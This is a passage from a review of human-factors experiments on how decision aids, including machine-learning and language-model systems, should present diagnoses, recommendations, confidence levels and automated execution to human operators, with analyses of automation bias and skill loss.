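After each choice, participants with bar charts had three seconds to say whether the system's information had been accurate. They were right in 94% of missions without recommendations and 93% with them. The difference was statistically significant, and the researchers think it shows that people examine information less closely when they also get a recommendation. The workload ratings support this explanation, since the charts raised workload significantly only when there was no recommendation.

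Both findings can hold because a person can choose the right vehicle without noticing the system's error. In some missions, the system's mistake was too small to change which vehicle was better, so the correct response was to accept the recommendation and mark the information as inaccurate. Someone who followed the yellow outline without checking would choose correctly but miss the error.

In 100 missions, recommendations led to about four more correct choices and about one more misjudgement of the information. This is a net benefit for an operator who only has to choose a vehicle. It might not be for one who must also report faults, because a sensor error that does no harm today can be the first sign that the sensor is about to fail.

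The overall accuracy of 89% also doesn't show how well people handled wrong recommendations. Accepting every recommendation would have been right in 82.5% of missions, so participants must have rejected some of the wrong ones. They rejected about 37% of these if they accepted every correct recommendation, or about 61% if they accepted only 95% of the correct ones. Both figures are well below the 85% accuracy that people achieved without recommendations, although that 85% covers all missions, and those with wrong recommendations may have been harder. When the recommendation was wrong, people may therefore have chosen worse than they would have without one, even though their average accuracy was higher.

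Charts showing the system's reasoning helped people tell right recommendations from wrong ones, but also made them more inclined to agree with the system. Explanations can thus make a recommendation more persuasive as well as easier to check.

Reliability explains part of the difference between this experiment and the one on icing, since the vehicle system was right in 82.5% of cases and the icing aid in 70%. But with the pilots' stall rates, an aid would have to be right in about 83% of cases to match having no aid, so the icing aid would not have helped even if it had been as reliable as the vehicle system. The opportunity to check the recommendation probably matters more. The students had up to a minute and could see all the data that the system used. They also learned after every mission whether the recommendation had been right, which gave them plenty of practice at judging it. The pilots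 had to fly an aircraft that was close to stalling and may not have been able to see the ice.

### Reporting a state or moving a control

Which format is better also depends on what the operator has to do with the display. In *Compatibility and Consistency in Display-Control Systems*, Andre and Wickens (1992) had people perform a flight control task while responding to one of four analogue indicators, in either a status or a command format.

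For example, a needle could show how far an aircraft has strayed from its course. In a status format, the needle moves left when the aircraft is left of course, and the pilot steers right to correct it. In a command format, the needle moves right and the pilot follows it. A pilot who has to tell a colleague "we are left of course" can read this directly from the status needle, but has to mentally reverse the command needle's direction.

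Andre and Wickens found that the status format was better when people had to report the indicator's state aloud. When they had to correct it by hand, neither format had an advantage, even though the command format spares the operator from working out the movement. A display that names the action therefore doesn't always make the action faster or more accurate. In a crew, the pilot who monitors and reports may need a different display from the pilot who flies.

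The experiment also suggested that consistency between indicators matters, possibly more than how well any one indicator fits its task. If a cockpit mixed the two needle formats in the example, the pilot would have to steer away from one needle and towards another. Adding a well-designed command display to a panel of status displays could therefore cause confusion that doesn't appear when researchers test the new display by itself.

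These results show how people read and respond to an indicator, but not what happens when the indicator is wrong. They are relevant to the speed that designers hope to gain from a recommendation, while the icing and targeting experiments are relevant to the harm it can do.

### From the laboratory to certified equipment

The aids in these experiments were wrong far more often than regulators would allow in certified cockpit equipment. The next table applies the stall rates from the icing experiment to more reliable aids, assuming that pilots would respond to each message as they did in the experiment.

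| Reliability of the aid | Approaches with a stall | Share of those stalls that follow a wrong message |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 39% | 68% |
| 83% | 30% (same as no aid) | 50% |
| 95% | 22% | 21% |
| 99% | 19% | 5% |

Pilots probably would not respond in the same way, because people tend to rely more on an aid that rarely fails. But wrong messages already led to stalls in 89% of approaches, so that rate could rise by at most 11 percentage points. Even if every wrong message caused a stall, the overall stall rate at 95% reliability would be only about 22%. The harm from each wrong message is therefore a more useful result than the experiment's overall average.

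The comparison between formats is harder to apply to more reliable aids. An aid that is 99% reliable gives 99 right messages for every wrong one. If recommendations prevented just one more stall than situation displays in every 100 approaches with a right message, this would offset almost any disadvantage in the approach with a wrong one, provided that all stalls are equally serious. Small differences in performance with correct messages, which hardly matter in an experiment with a 70% reliable aid, could then determine which format is safer.

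Experiments of this size can't detect such differences. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a stall rate of 17% from one of 18%, researchers would need roughly 23,000 independent approaches with each display. Sarter and Schroeder's nine pilots flew a total of 180 approaches with each display, and approaches by the same pilot are not independent. Rovira and colleagues had 18 participants in all. These samples are large enough to detect big effects, such as the harm from wrong messages. But even if an experiment finds no difference between formats when the aid is right, one format could easily have an advantage that matters in service.

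The vehicle experiment had more participants, but they were students with an average age of 20 and about half an hour of initial training. Gegoff and colleagues note that novices differ from experts in motivation and cognitive skills, and that real vehicle operations are more complex. Experts might recognize a wrong recommendation sooner, or they might check less after years of seeing the equipment work. The icing experiment at least shows that professional training doesn't prevent the problem, since all 27 participants were commercial pilots.

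Laboratory participants also encounter errors regularly. One aid was wrong in 17.5% of missions, or about one in six, and the students had been told to expect some failures. A pilot or controller with certified equipment may work for years before the first serious error, and then has no recent practice at recognizing one. None of these experiments reproduces that situation, which would be hard to do in a session of a few hours.

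## Experiments on showing probabilities and confidence

A pilot who reads "tail ice" or "retract flaps" can't tell how likely the machine is to be right. Decision theory predicts that operators would do better if they knew this, provided that they have other evidence and weigh the probability properly. Researchers have tested this with multi-level alerts, numbers, and labels such as "highly confident".

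### Alerts with more than two levels

An ordinary alarm is either on or off. A graded alert, or likelihood alarm, has at least one level in between, so "caution" might mean that a fault is possible and "warning" that it is probable. It conveys much less information than a number, but the operator can read it at a glance.

In *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) gave people a tracking task, keeping a moving marker on target. The participants also had to watch four numbers and decide whether they came from a "signal". A simulated monitoring system alerted them to how likely a signal was. The researchers concluded that such graded alerts can help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily demanding more of it.

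Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, summarize the same results more cautiously. They write that graded alerts had no effect on tracking but improved performance on the signal task when tracking was difficult.

Their own two experiments, each with 12 student pilots, had less encouraging results. The pilots did a tracking task while watching a small traffic display for aircraft that would pass within three miles. The two-level alert either turned the display's border red or played a voice saying "conflict". The three-level version added an amber border, or the word "traffic", for borderline cases.

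The extra level had no general benefit. In the first experiment, it left detection accuracy unchanged and increased tracking error by about 7%. It sped up responses when tracking was easy but slowed them when tracking was hard, the condition in which Sorkin and colleagues had found the benefit. In the second experiment, three-level alerts reduced detection accuracy during hard tracking, and the visual ones also slowed responses.

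The levels may explain this. The next table shows how often each message coincided with a real conflict, calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong alerts.

| Message | Experiment 1, two levels | Experiment 1, three levels | Experiment 2, two levels | Experiment 2, three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red or "conflict" | 78% | 81% | 72% | 71% |
| Amber or "traffic" | – | 48% | – | 50% |
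| No alert | 29% | 28% | 18% | 14% |

Red alerts were hardly more reliable with three alert levels than with two. Amber alerts were correct about half the time, but roughly half of all the aircraft were conflicts anyway, so amber did little more than prompt pilots to look for themselves. The experiments are therefore weak evidence against graded alerts whose levels differ more in how likely a conflict is.

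Changing when the alert went off mattered more than adding a level. The two-level alert produced as many false alarms as misses in the first experiment, and four times as many false alarms as misses in the second. Pilots' sensitivity, a measure of how well they told conflicts from other traffic, rose from 1.89 in the first experiment to 3.38 in the second, and tracking error fell by about 11%. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain such a large gain, and the two experiments used different pilots. But pilots who expect few misses can safely look away from the traffic display while the alert is silent.

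### Confidence that changes with each case

The strongest result in favour of showing confidence comes from a sequel to the first icing study. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. The pilots used an aid based on a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to help them detect and handle icing.

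One group of 15 pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other 15 saw continually updated information about the aid's confidence in its current judgement. The second group had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

Both groups knew something about the aid's reliability, so the experiment compares information about the aid's average reliability with information about the case at hand. Decision theory predicts the observed advantage of the case-specific information.

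The reversals show pilots recovering from a mistake, which most display experiments don't measure. A pilot who responds to "tail ice" by pulling back, and finds that the aircraft is still stalling, has to drop the diagnosis quickly. Knowing from the start that the aid might be wrong may make that easier. The lower number of stalls could therefore come from better first responses, quicker corrections, or both.

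### Which number to show

McGuirl and Sarter's pilots saw how confident the aid was at that moment. Often the only available figures are from tests of the equipment, and these can express the same performance in several ways. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, compared three of them:

- The overall success rate is the share of all outputs, alerts and silences together, that are right.
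- The predictive values are the chance that an alert is true and the chance that a silence is right.
- The hit rate is the share of real threats that set off an alert, and the correct-rejection rate is the share of harmless cases in which the detector stays silent.

The hit rate is easy to mistake for the chance that an alarm is true. Suppose a baggage scanner has a hit rate of 90% and a correct-rejection rate of 90%, and one bag in 100 contains a threat. Of 1,000 bags, 10 contain a threat, and the scanner flags 9 of them. It also flags 99 of the 990 harmless bags. Only 9 of the 108 alarms are true, so an alarm has about an 8% chance of being true.

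The gap depends on the base rate. If 30% of the bags contained a threat, the chance that an alarm is true would be 79%, and it would reach 90% only if half of them did. The hit rate is the same in all three cases, so an operator can't work out from it how likely an alarm is to be true without also knowing the base rate and being able to do the calculation.

In the experiment, 60 university students steered simulated drones, again a tracking task, and searched photos from the drones for a person. They could see only one task at a time, so every look at the photos interrupted the steering. A detector gave a spoken alert, "Danger", when it detected a threat. Each student completed 50 trials with a less reliable detector and 50 with a more reliable one, and saw one of the three kinds of figure.

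| | Less reliable detector | More reliable detector |
|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate | 74% | 90% |
| Chance that an alert is true | 54% | 78% |
| Chance that a silence is right | 92% | 97% |
| Hit rate | 87% | 93% |
| Correct-rejection rate | 69% | 89% |

The choice of statistics shown mainly affected what students did when the detector was silent. With the less reliable detector, students who saw the predictive values accepted the silence without checking in 84% of cases, compared with 47% for those who saw the overall success rate and 38% for those who saw the hit and correct-rejection rates. A student who mistook the correct-rejection rate of 69% for the chance that a silence was right would check far more often than the true chance of 92% justified.

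The unnecessary checks hurt tracking. Students who saw the hit and correct-rejection rates had combined scores about 6% to 9% lower than the other groups. But they were about as accurate at finding threats, so the figures wasted their attention without causing more wrong decisions about the photos. Misreading a number might do more harm when threats are rarer than in this experiment, where they appeared in 30% of trials.

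The problem occurred despite training, in which every student had to calculate their group's figure correctly from an example before starting the task. The researchers did not tell students the base rate, and note that students might use hit rates better if they knew it. The experiment also had no group without a figure, so it ranks the three figures but doesn't show that any of them is better than showing none.

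Students would probably have done best by never checking a silent detector, although Du and colleagues treat 92% and 97% as the ideal shares of silences to accept. Students couldn't tell which silences were wrong before looking, so the best policy was the same for every silence. With the less reliable detector, a check could gain less than 0.4 points on average and took at least a second away from a ten-second tracking trial. The ranking doesn't change, because the group with the predictive values also came closest to never checking.

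### Using the information without gaining from it

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, found no overall benefit from confidence information. They used a version of the task in which participants choose the better of two uninhabited vehicles. The system recommended a vehicle on each of 200 missions and was right in 75% of them. For 67 of the 131 students, each recommendation was labelled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". These students knew from their training that highly confident recommendations were right 90% of the time and somewhat confident ones 60%.

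The labels had no overall effect on accuracy, decision time, workload, trust or perceived usability, but the students did respond to them. When the system was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of its wrong recommendations but also more of its right ones, took longer to decide, and rated their workload higher. They were more sceptical of its advice, but their ability to tell good advice from bad did not differ significantly between the two labels.

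Tatasciore and colleagues attribute the contrast with the icing experiment to how much the aid's accuracy differed between confidence levels. McGuirl and Sarter's aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and 25% of the time when it was low. Some of the pilots said they always disagreed with low-confidence advice. This was usually the correct decision, but it meant they also rejected the advice when it was right.

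The vehicle system's advice was right more often than not even when its confidence was low, so a student with no other evidence should always have followed it. The confidence label could therefore help only by showing students when to examine the data more closely.

### When confidence can help

Two conditions follow from this contrast. The stated confidence has to separate right outputs from wrong ones, and the operator needs a better alternative when confidence is low. If a share s of the advice has low confidence and is right with probability p, and the operator's alternative is right with probability u in those cases, replacing the advice changes overall accuracy by

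s × (u − p).

The next table applies this to the two aids, assuming that half the advice has low confidence and that there are only two options. Half is the actual share for the vehicle system but an assumption for the icing aid. The 80% in the last column is also an assumption.

| | Low-confidence advice right | Effect of doing the opposite | Effect of own judgement that is right 80% of the time |
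|---|---|---|---|
| Icing aid | 25% | +25 points | +27.5 points |
| Vehicle system | 60% | −10 points | +10 points |

The icing aid was an unusually favourable case for showing confidence. A well-calibrated aid that picks the more likely of two options is at least 50% confident in its choice, so doing the opposite of what it advises can't improve accuracy on average. If most aids are like this, stated confidence will mainly help operators who have evidence of their own, and the improvement McGuirl and Sarter found may be larger than a better-designed aid would produce.

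The students in the vehicle experiment had such evidence, since the screen showed everything they needed to work out the answer. But students without labels could examine the same data, and everyone had up to 25 seconds per mission and no other task. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that confidence may be more useful when a second task competes for attention, and they note that the studies in which graded alarms helped had one. Wickens and Colcombe's pilots also had a second task but gained nothing, so a second task may be necessary for confidence to help, but it isn't sufficient.

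Tatasciore and colleagues cite work by Bartlett and McCarley in which people judged whether images contained more blue or more orange dots, with help from an aid that showed its confidence as a rating, as odds such as 39:1, or as a percentage. Here too, none of these formats improved how well people used the aid. Format can matter in other tasks, though. Du and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to tell friendly soldiers from hostile ones. They relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined its reliability with its identification than when it showed the two separately.

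### Do people weigh the number correctly?

Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each. After each image, an aid displayed a 75%, 50% or 25% chance that the image contained a target. These probabilities matched the actual share of images with targets.

With clear images, the students reported a target in about 77% of cases rated at 75%, 52% rated at 50%, and 34% rated at 25%. The researchers took this as evidence that people adjust their trust to the stated confidence. They also saw a drawback, which they likened to automation bias. Students reported targets in 63% of the target-free images rated at 75%, compared with 36% of target-free images when they had no aid.

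When a target is likely, a person who wants to be right as often as possible should report one on weaker visual evidence, so more false alarms are not necessarily a mistake. Accuracy is a better test. The reported averages imply that students were right in about 70% of the images in each group, those rated at 75% and those rated at 25%. Someone who ignored the images and answered "target" at 75% and "no target" at 25% would have been right in 75% of each.

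By this measure, the students followed the number too little. They chose each answer roughly as often as its stated probability, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. This lowers accuracy because it means sometimes choosing the less likely answer without good reason. An aid that recommended the more likely answer might have prevented some of these errors. Operators with better evidence than a one-second glance would have more reason to go against the stated probability.

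The aid's reputation also affected its influence. Some students used an aid described as advanced and the others used one described as obsolete, although both gave equally accurate probabilities. When the images were poor and the aid gave a 75% probability of a target, students reported a target in about 85% of cases with the "advanced" aid and 74% with the "obsolete" one. Operators can therefore make different decisions from the same probability, depending on what they believe about its source.

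### Probabilities or advice about icy roads

*Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) compares showing people a probability with recommending an action. Participants played the manager of a road maintenance company, who could pay to salt the roads before a cold night or risk a larger penalty if the roads froze. All of them saw a forecast of the overnight low temperature. Some also saw an estimate of its uncertainty, and others received advice on whether to salt.

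A good manager has to salt even when the probability of freezing is low. If salting costs a sixth of the penalty, for instance, it saves money on average whenever the chance of freezing exceeds about 17%. Even if every decision is correct, the salt will often turn out not to have been needed.

People who saw uncertainty information made better decisions overall and trusted the forecast more. They were more likely than people who saw only a temperature to salt the roads when they should and to hold back when salting wasn't worthwhile. When the forecasts became less accurate, people with conventional forecasts grew reluctant to act, but uncertainty information reduced this effect.

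In a later study, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn varied how often the advice to salt roads proved unnecessary. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, but a slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Adding a probability to the forecast improved people's decisions and their willingness to follow the advice.

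This result favours probabilities more than the theory predicts. The participants had no weather instruments of their own, so a perfect reasoner could have done just as well by following advice based on the right decision threshold. A likely explanation is that the probability changes how people see a false alarm. A mild night makes the advice "salt the roads" look wrong, but it is the expected result after a forecast of a 25% chance of freezing, so the manager has less reason to ignore the next warning.

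Probabilities can therefore help even an operator who has no independent evidence, because they make correct but cautious advice easier to accept. The benefit should be greatest where missing an event is much worse than responding needlessly, since good advice will then produce many false alarms. This benefit does not apply in the same way to the vehicle task, where both mistakes counted equally.

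### Confidence from machine learning and language models

Many machine-learning systems produce a score for every possible answer, so designers can easily display the scores. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) compared scores shown as decimals with scores shown as traffic lights. The 104 participants answered ten customer emails by choosing from eight prepared replies that the system had ranked. The top-ranked reply was wrong for two of the emails, and in both cases the correct reply was ranked second.

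The two formats produced opposite results for these emails.

| Scores of the wrong and the correct reply | Traffic lights | Correct with traffic lights | Correct with decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 84% | 96% |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | Both yellow | 88% | 66% |

A red light may have discouraged people from choosing the correct reply to the first email. For the second email, two yellow lights made the replies look equally good, so people had to compare them. With decimals, a wrong reply had a clearly higher number. Workload ratings did not differ significantly.

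Two emails are too few to show which format works better, and Markus and colleagues acknowledge that the emails may have differed in difficulty. The result still illustrates a general problem with colours and labels. The designer decides where yellow ends and red begins, and that boundary can hide a large difference in scores or exaggerate a small one.

Language models add a further difficulty because they express confidence through their wording as well as through numbers. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) had people estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's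 internal confidence, people judged the answers' accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Good calibration alone doesn't make confidence useful. A system that is right 75% of the time and shows 75% for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help an operator choose which answers to check. Another system might be badly calibrated, showing 99% when it is right and 95% when it is wrong. An operator who had learned this pattern could find every error, while one who took the numbers literally would accept all the wrong answers.

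Miscalibrated confidence can do harm whether it is too high or too low. Suppose a system displays 90% confidence in a set of answers but only 60% of them are right, while the operator alone would get 80% right. Following the system then lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points. If the system instead displays 60% confidence but is right in 90% of cases, an operator who decides alone is 10 points less accurate than the system.

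Experience may not correct such mistakes quickly. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies of people using AI for decisions under risk or uncertainty. In the one that deliberately introduced AI errors, people's reliance fell less than their stated trust. None of the six formally measured whether reliance tracked the system's accuracy. A drop in reported trust is therefore poor evidence that operators have started to check a system more carefully.

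Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested miscalibration directly in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy*. In their first experiment, miscalibrated confidence made people rely on the system less appropriately and benefit less from its help, and people had trouble detecting the miscalibration. In the second, the researchers told people how well calibrated the system was. This helped them recognize the problem, but they then trusted the system so little that they also rejected useful advice, and their decisions were no better. Correcting the confidence scores against the system's past results before operators see them is therefore better than warning operators that the scores are miscalibrated.

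## Experiments comparing recommendations with execution by the machine

A machine that carries out its own decision saves the operator the work of acting, but it also removes a step in which the operator might have noticed a mistake. Researchers can measure both effects by giving several groups of people the same diagnosis and varying only how much of the response the machine carries out.

### A simulated life-support plant

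Manzey and colleagues compared recommendations with execution by the machine in an experiment with 56 engineering students, who supervised a simulated plant that controlled the air in a space capsule. When something failed, such as a valve that leaked or stuck open, an alarm came on and the student had to find the cause and send the right repair order. The repair took 60 seconds, during which the student or the machine had to keep the affected system steady.

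The researchers randomly divided the students into four groups of 14. One group had no aid, and the others each had a different one:

- The first aid named the fault, which makes it an information display.
- The second named the fault and listed the actions to take, which is a recommendation.
- The third named the fault, listed the actions and carried them all out once the student confirmed, which is execution on approval.

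None of the aids stated how likely its diagnosis was to be right.

To check a diagnosis, students had to click on a tank, flow meter or graph, which then showed its reading for ten seconds, so the computer could log what each student had looked at. Two to four readings were enough to check most diagnoses, but the most complex faults also required the student to intervene in the plant and watch what happened.

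All the students spent a 4.5-hour session learning the plant and passed a test on it. The researchers told those with an aid that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check its diagnoses. On the second day, students worked five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks, and those with an aid had it in the middle three. The aid correctly diagnosed all 18 faults in those three blocks, then gave a wrong diagnosis for an extra fault at the end of the fourth block.

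### What execution saved

| | Diagnosis | Diagnosis and recommendation | Execution on approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify a fault | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
| Time with oxygen out of range | 142.5 s | 137.6 s | 103.1 s |
| Students who followed the first wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 (42.9%) | 7 of 14 (50%) | 5 of 14 (35.7%) |

Students with any of the aids sent the right repair order first time for nearly all the correctly diagnosed faults, compared with 91% for the unaided group. Adding recommended actions to the diagnosis saved no time. Having the machine carry out the repair once the student approved it saved more than seven seconds per fault and reduced workload the most. Students with this aid also improved immediately at their second task, recording carbon dioxide levels, while the other aided groups improved more slowly.

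It is unsurprising that students controlled oxygen better with the third aid, because only that aid also steadied the plant during the repair. The faster identification is harder to explain, since all three aids gave the same diagnosis and timing ended when the repair order was sent. Manzey and colleagues conclude that students accepted the diagnosis more quickly when the machine was going to do the rest. Confirming a plan probably also takes fewer clicks than choosing a repair order from a menu, which may account for part of the time saved.

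The logs give some support to the first explanation. Across all three groups, students opened about 93.5% of the readings they needed. For the most complex faults, though, the students with execution on approval completed fewer of the necessary checks than the other two groups. Most opened the readings but tended to skip the test interventions. They never had to operate the controls during a repair, and they seem to have become reluctant to operate them for checks too.

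### The first wrong diagnosis

Thirteen of the 14 unaided students correctly identified the fault that the aids got wrong, so the evidence needed to identify it was available. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis.

The differences between the three aids were not significant, but with 14 people per group and one wrong diagnosis each, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of around 50 percentage points. Confirming a true difference between 50% and 36% would take nearly 200 people per group. The result is therefore weak evidence against the icing and targeting experiments, in which wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong information. It is compatible with execution on approval being considerably safer than a recommendation when the machine is wrong, or somewhat more dangerous.

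Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because they noticed that something didn't fit. Those who missed it spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students had looked at the readings without taking them in.

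They tested this in a second experiment with 88 students, all of whom had execution on approval. As soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the researchers asked what the student had checked and seen. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what the readings showed. Three of these four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the actual flow was much lower. The fifth knew about the contradiction but followed the aid anyway, and he could not give a clear reason.

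People can thus show automation bias not only by failing to check or by dismissing what they find, but also by carrying out the whole check without paying attention. This is a problem for any system that relies on approval, because a log showing that the operator opened the evidence and then clicked "approve" doesn't establish that the operator reviewed the decision.

Seeing the aid fail made students more careful. Of the 44 who had already seen one wrong diagnosis that day, two followed the later wrong one, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. In the two groups that worked with the aid for longest, students who had seen an early failure later opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, and the others opened 92%. Those who had seen a failure regained their trust in the aid over about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking. Including machine errors in training therefore looks worthwhile,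 although the experiment lasted hours and operators would need to keep up the habit of checking for months or years.

### When the machine stops helping

In the fifth block of the first experiment, everyone worked without an aid again. None of the aided groups had become worse at diagnosing faults, and on average they were faster than in the first block. Students who had received only diagnoses or recommendations had also become considerably better at keeping the oxygen in range since the first block, while those with execution on approval had become slightly worse at it.

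The weakness appeared in the skill that only this group had stopped practising. The researchers describe the signs of it as weak, and the difference became significant when they combined the other two groups. They also think the loss may be greater in real work than in a few hours in a laboratory.

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had found a similar trade-off with 30 people and a different control task. They automated various combinations of monitoring, generating options, choosing an option and carrying it out. Automating the carrying out improved performance most, but only while the machine worked. After a failure, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. Automating the choice of option lowered workload and made people more aware of the situation, but improved performance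 only slightly.

In their experiment, performance was significantly worse when the person and the machine generated the options together than when either did so alone, so sharing a step between them isn't necessarily a safe compromise.

An experiment with an earlier version of the life-support plant seems to show the opposite. *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world* (Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues, 2002) compared a computerized guide to finding faults, an aid that diagnosed the fault and recommended a recovery, and an aid that also carried out the recovery unless the operator objected. When the aid failed completely, in 10% of trials, operators used to recommendations slowed down more in identifying faults than operators used to execution. Operators with execution had also spent more time investigating faults while the aid was working, and Lorenz and colleagues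 concluded that they were free to do so because the aid handled the repair.

Manzey and colleagues point out a confound in the earlier experiment. Operators could not shorten the fixed veto period, so checking during it did not delay the repair, whereas any time spent checking a recommendation did. Operators may therefore have checked more during the veto period because they had free time, not because the machine would carry out the repair. Strong practice effects make the result even harder to interpret.

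In the later experiment, an early click on "confirm" started the repair at once, and students with that aid spent significantly less time checking than those who received only a diagnosis. To separate the effect of execution from that of time pressure, an experiment would have to guarantee people the same checking time whether the machine recommended an action or executed it. For now, the comparison suggests that a fixed pause before the machine acts may encourage checking, but the pause also adds delay, which counts against review in the formula from decision theory.

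The two experiments found effects in different skills, so they conflict less than they first appear to. Lorenz and colleagues measured how quickly people diagnosed a fault after the aid failed, and their execution group had kept practising diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues found a loss of skill in steadying the plant by hand, which their execution group had not been doing. Both results fit the idea that people stay good at the parts of the job they continue to do.

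### Approving an action or correcting it afterwards

An operator supervising several machines at once has little time to approve each action. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, studied this with four simulated drones that photographed people on the ground. The operator had to make sure each target was correctly labelled as friendly, enemy or neutral, and then choose a safe route for a convoy. The analysis covered 41 people, most with little or no drone experience, who each flew a five-minute mission in every condition.

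With no help, operators chose every label themselves. With a recommendation, operators saw a message with a suggested label, which they had to select from a menu and confirm. Under execution on approval, the label was already selected and the operator only had to confirm or change it. In the last condition, the drone labelled the target and filed it as solved, and the operator could change the label later. Rebensky and colleagues call this "veto", but it is direct execution with a chance of correction, since the drone didn't wait for an objection.

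| | No help | Recommendation | Execution on approval | Direct execution, correctable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload rating | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| People who chose the wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The recommendation was barely better than no help. The drones missed two of 26 targets and mislabelled two of the 24 they found, so without supervision they would have correctly identified 22 of 26, or about 85%. People who received recommendations therefore did about as well as the drones would have alone. Filling in the label in advance raised accuracy by four points, even though the operator saw the same advice and had the same right to change it. Part of the apparent benefit of giving the machine more authority may come from saving the operator a few clicks in a hurried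 task.

Approval and direct execution did not differ significantly in accuracy, workload or distress. But under direct execution, people left the largest share of wrong labels uncorrected and found the fewest of the targets that the drones had missed. This hardly affected the average because the drones made only four errors per mission. There were too few wrong routes to rank the formats.

Rebensky and colleagues favour approval for identifying targets and cite an earlier study of multiple drones that also found the greatest improvement when the machine asked for consent. Neither result concerns a true veto with a countdown, which might give operators a clearer moment to look.

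Leaving the last step to the human also helped professional pilots with another of their tasks. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) describes an experiment in which 12 pilots flew a simulator along a set path while watching lights and gauges and attacking ground targets. In one condition, the machine found and identified the target and selected the weapon, and the pilot checked this and fired. In another, the machine also fired. Hancock had expected pilots to do better on their other tasks when the machine handled the targets completely. They kept to the path better with either form of automation than with none, but they responded faster to the lights and gauges when they fired the weapon themselves.

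This may be because watching a machine act also takes effort. Pilots knew that after the fully automated trial they would have to report how many targets the machine had correctly destroyed, so full automation replaced firing with checking and counting. Without having to report this, they might have ignored the targets and had more attention to spare. A pilot who remains responsible for the weapons can't reasonably ignore the targets, so the design was realistic in this respect, but it measures only the effort of supervised execution.

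### Letting the machine decide when it is sure

In these experiments, each format applied to every case, whereas the scheduling program LookOut switched formats depending on how confident it was. A system can likewise decide the cases it is sure about and refer the rest to a person. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) shows how to find the best division of cases between the system and the person, and tests it on fact-checking.

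In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements as true or false and earned more for accurate answers. They could search the internet, and for each statement they saw a probability that it was true, which the researchers had derived from the language model GPT-4o and calibrated.

If x is the stated probability, a machine that decides alone picks the more likely answer and is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). Let V(x) be the share of correct answers from people who see x. The machine should decide wherever max(x, 1 − x) exceeds V(x), and people should decide elsewhere. The researchers estimated V from the first stage, which gives the following comparison at four values of x.

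| Stated probability that the statement is true | Machine alone right | People who see the probability right |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did a lot better than the machine when it was unsure and slightly worse when it was fairly sure. The two performed equally well when the machine's probability was about 33% or 69%, so the best design lets the machine decide outside that range and refers cases within it to people.

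For referred cases, the designer also has to choose how much information to show. If V is convex, meaning its curve bends upwards, showing the exact probability is at least as good as showing a rounded or averaged one. This would fail if people cut their effort so much when they saw a high-confidence prediction that their accuracy dropped. People did put in less effort, spending about 40% less time on statements rated at 100% than on those rated at 50%, but this did not outweigh the value of the information.

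The researchers then predicted the accuracy of several designs.

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People, in every case | Only the overall share of true statements | 67.3% |
| People, in every case | One of three probabilities, like a traffic light | 73.2% |
| People, in every case | The exact probability | 73.5% |
| The machine, in every case | – | 73.3% |
| The machine when sure, otherwise people | Only the share of true statements among referred cases | 74.8% |
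| The machine when sure, otherwise people | The exact probability | 75.1% |

A second stage tested the five designs that involve people. The registered plan (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2024, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*) called for 2,000 new participants, each judging eight statements under every design. Measured accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction for each design. The mixed design that showed exact probabilities performed best, but the difference between it and the one that withheld them was not statistically significant.

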